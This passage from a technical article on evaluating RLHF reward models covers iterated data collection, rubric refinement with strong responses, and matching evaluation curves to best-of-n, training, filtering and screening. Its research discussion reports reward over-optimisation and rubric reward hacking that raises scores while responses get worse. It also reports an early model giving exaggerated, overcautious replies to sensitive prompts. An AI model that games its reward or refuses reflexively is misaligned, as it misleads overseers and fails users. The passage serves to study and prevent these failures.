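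A controlled experiment tested whether the method worked simply by supplying more data. It used two reward models, each trained on about 44,000 comparisons. The first model's data came only from the initial models' responses, while the second's was divided equally among the initial models, best-of-n sampling and the weekly models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained with the second reward model.

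The comparison shows that the source of the data matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's accuracy among the best responses. The two language models also trained on different prompts, because most prompts came from the same datasets as the preference comparisons. Bai and colleagues didn't report accuracy by quality level for the two reward models, which would have shown where the second one improved.

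For their harmlessness data, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers try to provoke harmful answers and mark the more harmful of two responses, so the data covered many ways to behave badly but few sophisticated ways to handle a harmful request. As a result, an early language model learned to give the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, for example by recommending therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure. More data of the same kind wouldn't have taught it a better answer. They partly corrected this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and planned to have crowdworkers choose the best response instead of the worst.

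Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, examined how long such cycles keep helping. They simulated four rounds using a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a language model with 410 million and proxy reward models with 70 or 160 million. Each round added comparisons for 1,000 prompts. With the first round's reward model, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, although some over-optimisation remained. Most methods improved little after the third round.

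Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it used the most data. But even a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons avoided the first round's collapse. This supports Bai and colleagues' conclusion that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

The new data may have helped by correcting serious mistakes, without improving the ranking of excellent responses as Bai and colleagues had in mind. An optimised language model produces responses that the previous reward model scored highly, including bad ones that it overrated, and fresh labels may have corrected those errors. An evaluator could separate the two effects by measuring accuracy before and after each round, both in the top bands by score and in the top bands by true quality.

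Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original language model was the safest choice. Continuing from the previous round's model kept both its progress and its faults. Once such a model had over-optimised again in the second round, better reward models couldn't correct it, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. A repaired reward model may therefore look ineffective if the developer tests it on a language model that the old reward model has already damaged.

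### Refining rubrics on pairs of strong responses

Another way to improve a reward model's accuracy on the best responses is to train it on excellent responses from a stronger language model. In *Chasing the Tail*, adding about 5,000 such responses to a conventional reward model's training data didn't make it more useful for training language models. The researchers suspect that a reward model can learn superficial features of the stronger model's writing. Other groups have succeeded with far larger datasets.

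They used the strong responses to improve rubrics instead. GPT-4.1 first wrote a list of weighted criteria for each prompt. It then compared two responses and added or revised criteria in the current rubric to capture the differences it found. In the repeated version, the rubric scored a pool of responses, and the two highest-scoring ones became the next pair to compare.

"Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the diverse set came from several strong models. Qwen3-8B-Base was then trained by reinforcement learning with each rubric. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred each resulting model to the finished Qwen3-8B.

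| Training | General prompts (%) | LMArena prompts (%) | Health (%) | Finance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2 | 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Imitating great responses | 35.9 | 29.6 | 25.8 | 26.0 |
| Rubric from the prompt alone | 31.3 | 29.7 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| Refined with one good pair | 33.5 | 32.8 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| Refined with one great pair | 36.8 | 33.1 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Refined with four great pairs | 38.7 | 34.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |
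| Refined with four diverse great pairs | 39.7 | 35.1 | 34.4 | 49.6 |

With 1,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The improvement from the first rubric to the last is much larger than chance would explain on all three tests of that size. The differences between the last two rows could each be due to chance, although all four are in the same direction. Imitating the great responses beat the unrefined rubric on general and health prompts, so much of the gain from refinement there only closed the gap with that simpler method.

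The most informative comparison is between one good pair and one great pair. In the accuracy test described earlier, the good pair improved the rubric's accuracy more on low-reward responses, and the great pair improved it more on high-reward ones. The great pair produced the better language model on all four tests. Across the five rubrics, the win rate on general prompts correlates more strongly with high-reward accuracy (0.97) than with low-reward accuracy (0.79). We would expect these results if errors among the best responses matter most, but five closely related rubrics aren't enough evidence to establish this.

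In longer runs on health and finance prompts, language models trained with the initial rubric, or with a rubric refined on a single pair, peaked early and then declined quickly. Refining the rubric with diverse pairs of great responses delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

The main weakness of these results is that GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the finished models. The researchers chose this design so that a difference in taste between two judges couldn't affect the comparison. But it means the win rates measure how well the rubrics conveyed GPT-4.1's preferences, which may differ from what people want. Scores on HealthBench, which uses criteria written by experts, rose from 0.300 with the initial rubric to 0.351 with the last one, which makes it less likely that the whole improvement reflects GPT-4.1's preferences.

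Another problem is that training against a rubric can raise rubric scores while making responses worse overall. HealthBench can't rule this out, because it also grades responses against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a medical training run in which a panel of three leading language models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when judging by the rubric. When models of the same class judged without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. The rubric had rewarded completeness more directly than it penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevant material. The win rates in *Chasing the Tail* come from direct comparisons of whole responses, which gives some protection against this failure, but an independent judge and human raters would give more.

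### Matching the curve to the use

An evaluator can start from how the developer will use the scores, since each use depends on different responses.

| Use | Main measurement | Responses to test | Reason to reject or repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Quality of the selected response, up to the planned n | Samples from the language model in use | Quality peaks before the planned n |
| Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n curve, top-band accuracy and a short training run | Samples from the starting model, then from trained versions | Trusted quality falls while the score rises |
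| Data filtering | Average quality of the share kept | The pool to be filtered, ranked across prompts | A stricter cut lowers quality |
| Screening | Share of bad responses caught for each share blocked | Typical responses plus enough bad ones to measure | Catching most bad responses blocks too many good ones |

For best-of-n, the developer should choose the reward model that gives the highest quality at the n their compute budget allows, even if another has higher pairwise accuracy. If the curve peaks at a smaller n, reducing n is an immediate remedy. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking the upper tail of scores for the same purpose, as an audit before deployment. The audit requires quality to be verified independently, partly because a developer could otherwise use the check to optimise against a weak reward model.

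For **reinforcement learning**, the amount of optimisation determines which quantiles matter. Under the training formula with evenly spread scores, about 63 percent of the trained model's responses come from a top share of the starting model's responses, by score, of roughly

$$e^{-(\mathrm{KL}+1)}$$

This is the top tenth for a KL divergence of 1.3 and the top twentieth for 2. For 10, it is the top 17 in a million, which no evaluator could sample directly. Real training also changes wording in ways that have little to do with the score, so the formula may overestimate how far up the ranking the language model has moved. Even so, a curve measured on the starting model's responses covers only the early part of a long training run.

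The developer should therefore use offline curves to shortlist reward models that suit the language model and its prompts, then run a short training test with each. The developer should also compare how much each reward model's scores vary across responses to the same prompt, since too little variation slows training. Viswanathan and colleagues add that this variation is useful only between responses of different quality, and that score differences between equally good responses are harmful.

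A second judge can show when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes tests every 20 steps in which the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same responses. If one judge is always too generous by the same amount, the gap between their scores doesn't grow, so a growing gap is the warning sign. When the gap starts to grow, the developer can stop, collect new comparisons from the current model and retrain the reward model.

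For **data filtering**, the developer should look at the curve at the share of responses they plan to keep. If the reward model selects poorly but ranks responses to the same prompt well, it needs training on ratings that are comparable across prompts, and more comparisons between top responses to the same prompt won't help much. Alternatively, the developer can keep a fixed number of responses per prompt, which avoids comparing responses across prompts.

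A reward model used for **screening** may have to block many other responses to catch most of the worst ones. In the constant-noise model, blocking the lowest-scoring tenth of responses catches 47 percent of the truly worst tenth. Catching 90 percent of them would require blocking about 39 percent of all responses. If that is too many, training data from around the cut-off will help more than comparisons between excellent responses.

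Before collecting new data to fix low accuracy in the top band, the developer should compare it with accuracy elsewhere on pairs with the same quality gap. If the two match, the reward model has no special weakness at the top, and reducing its errors at every level is the better remedy. If accuracy is lower at the top and annotators agree with each other on those pairs, the developer should collect comparisons of strong responses. If some of the highest-scoring responses are actually bad, labeling those responses is more urgent.

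### What a report should state

Other people can interpret or reproduce a curve only if its report includes:

- the exact reward model, its base model, and the sources of its training prompts and responses
- the language models that wrote the test responses, their sampling settings, and the numbers of prompts and responses
- who or what supplied the reference quality, and whether the same judge also wrote the training labels or rubrics
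- whether the quantiles rank quality or score, within prompts or across them, and whether the bands are separate or cumulative
- the rule for ties, and the share of ties in each band
- the number of prompts and pairs in each band, the average quality gap, and the agreement between annotators
- the confidence intervals, how the evaluator calculated them, and whether they cover one band or the whole curve
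- the accuracy expected from range restriction alone, plotted beside the measured accuracy
- for a selection curve, the largest n or smallest share with rated responses, and any assumption used to extend it
- for a training test, the algorithm, the KL penalty, the divergence reached, and the results at the end of training as well as at the best checkpoint
- how many reward models, bands and summary measures the evaluator tried before choosing which to highlight
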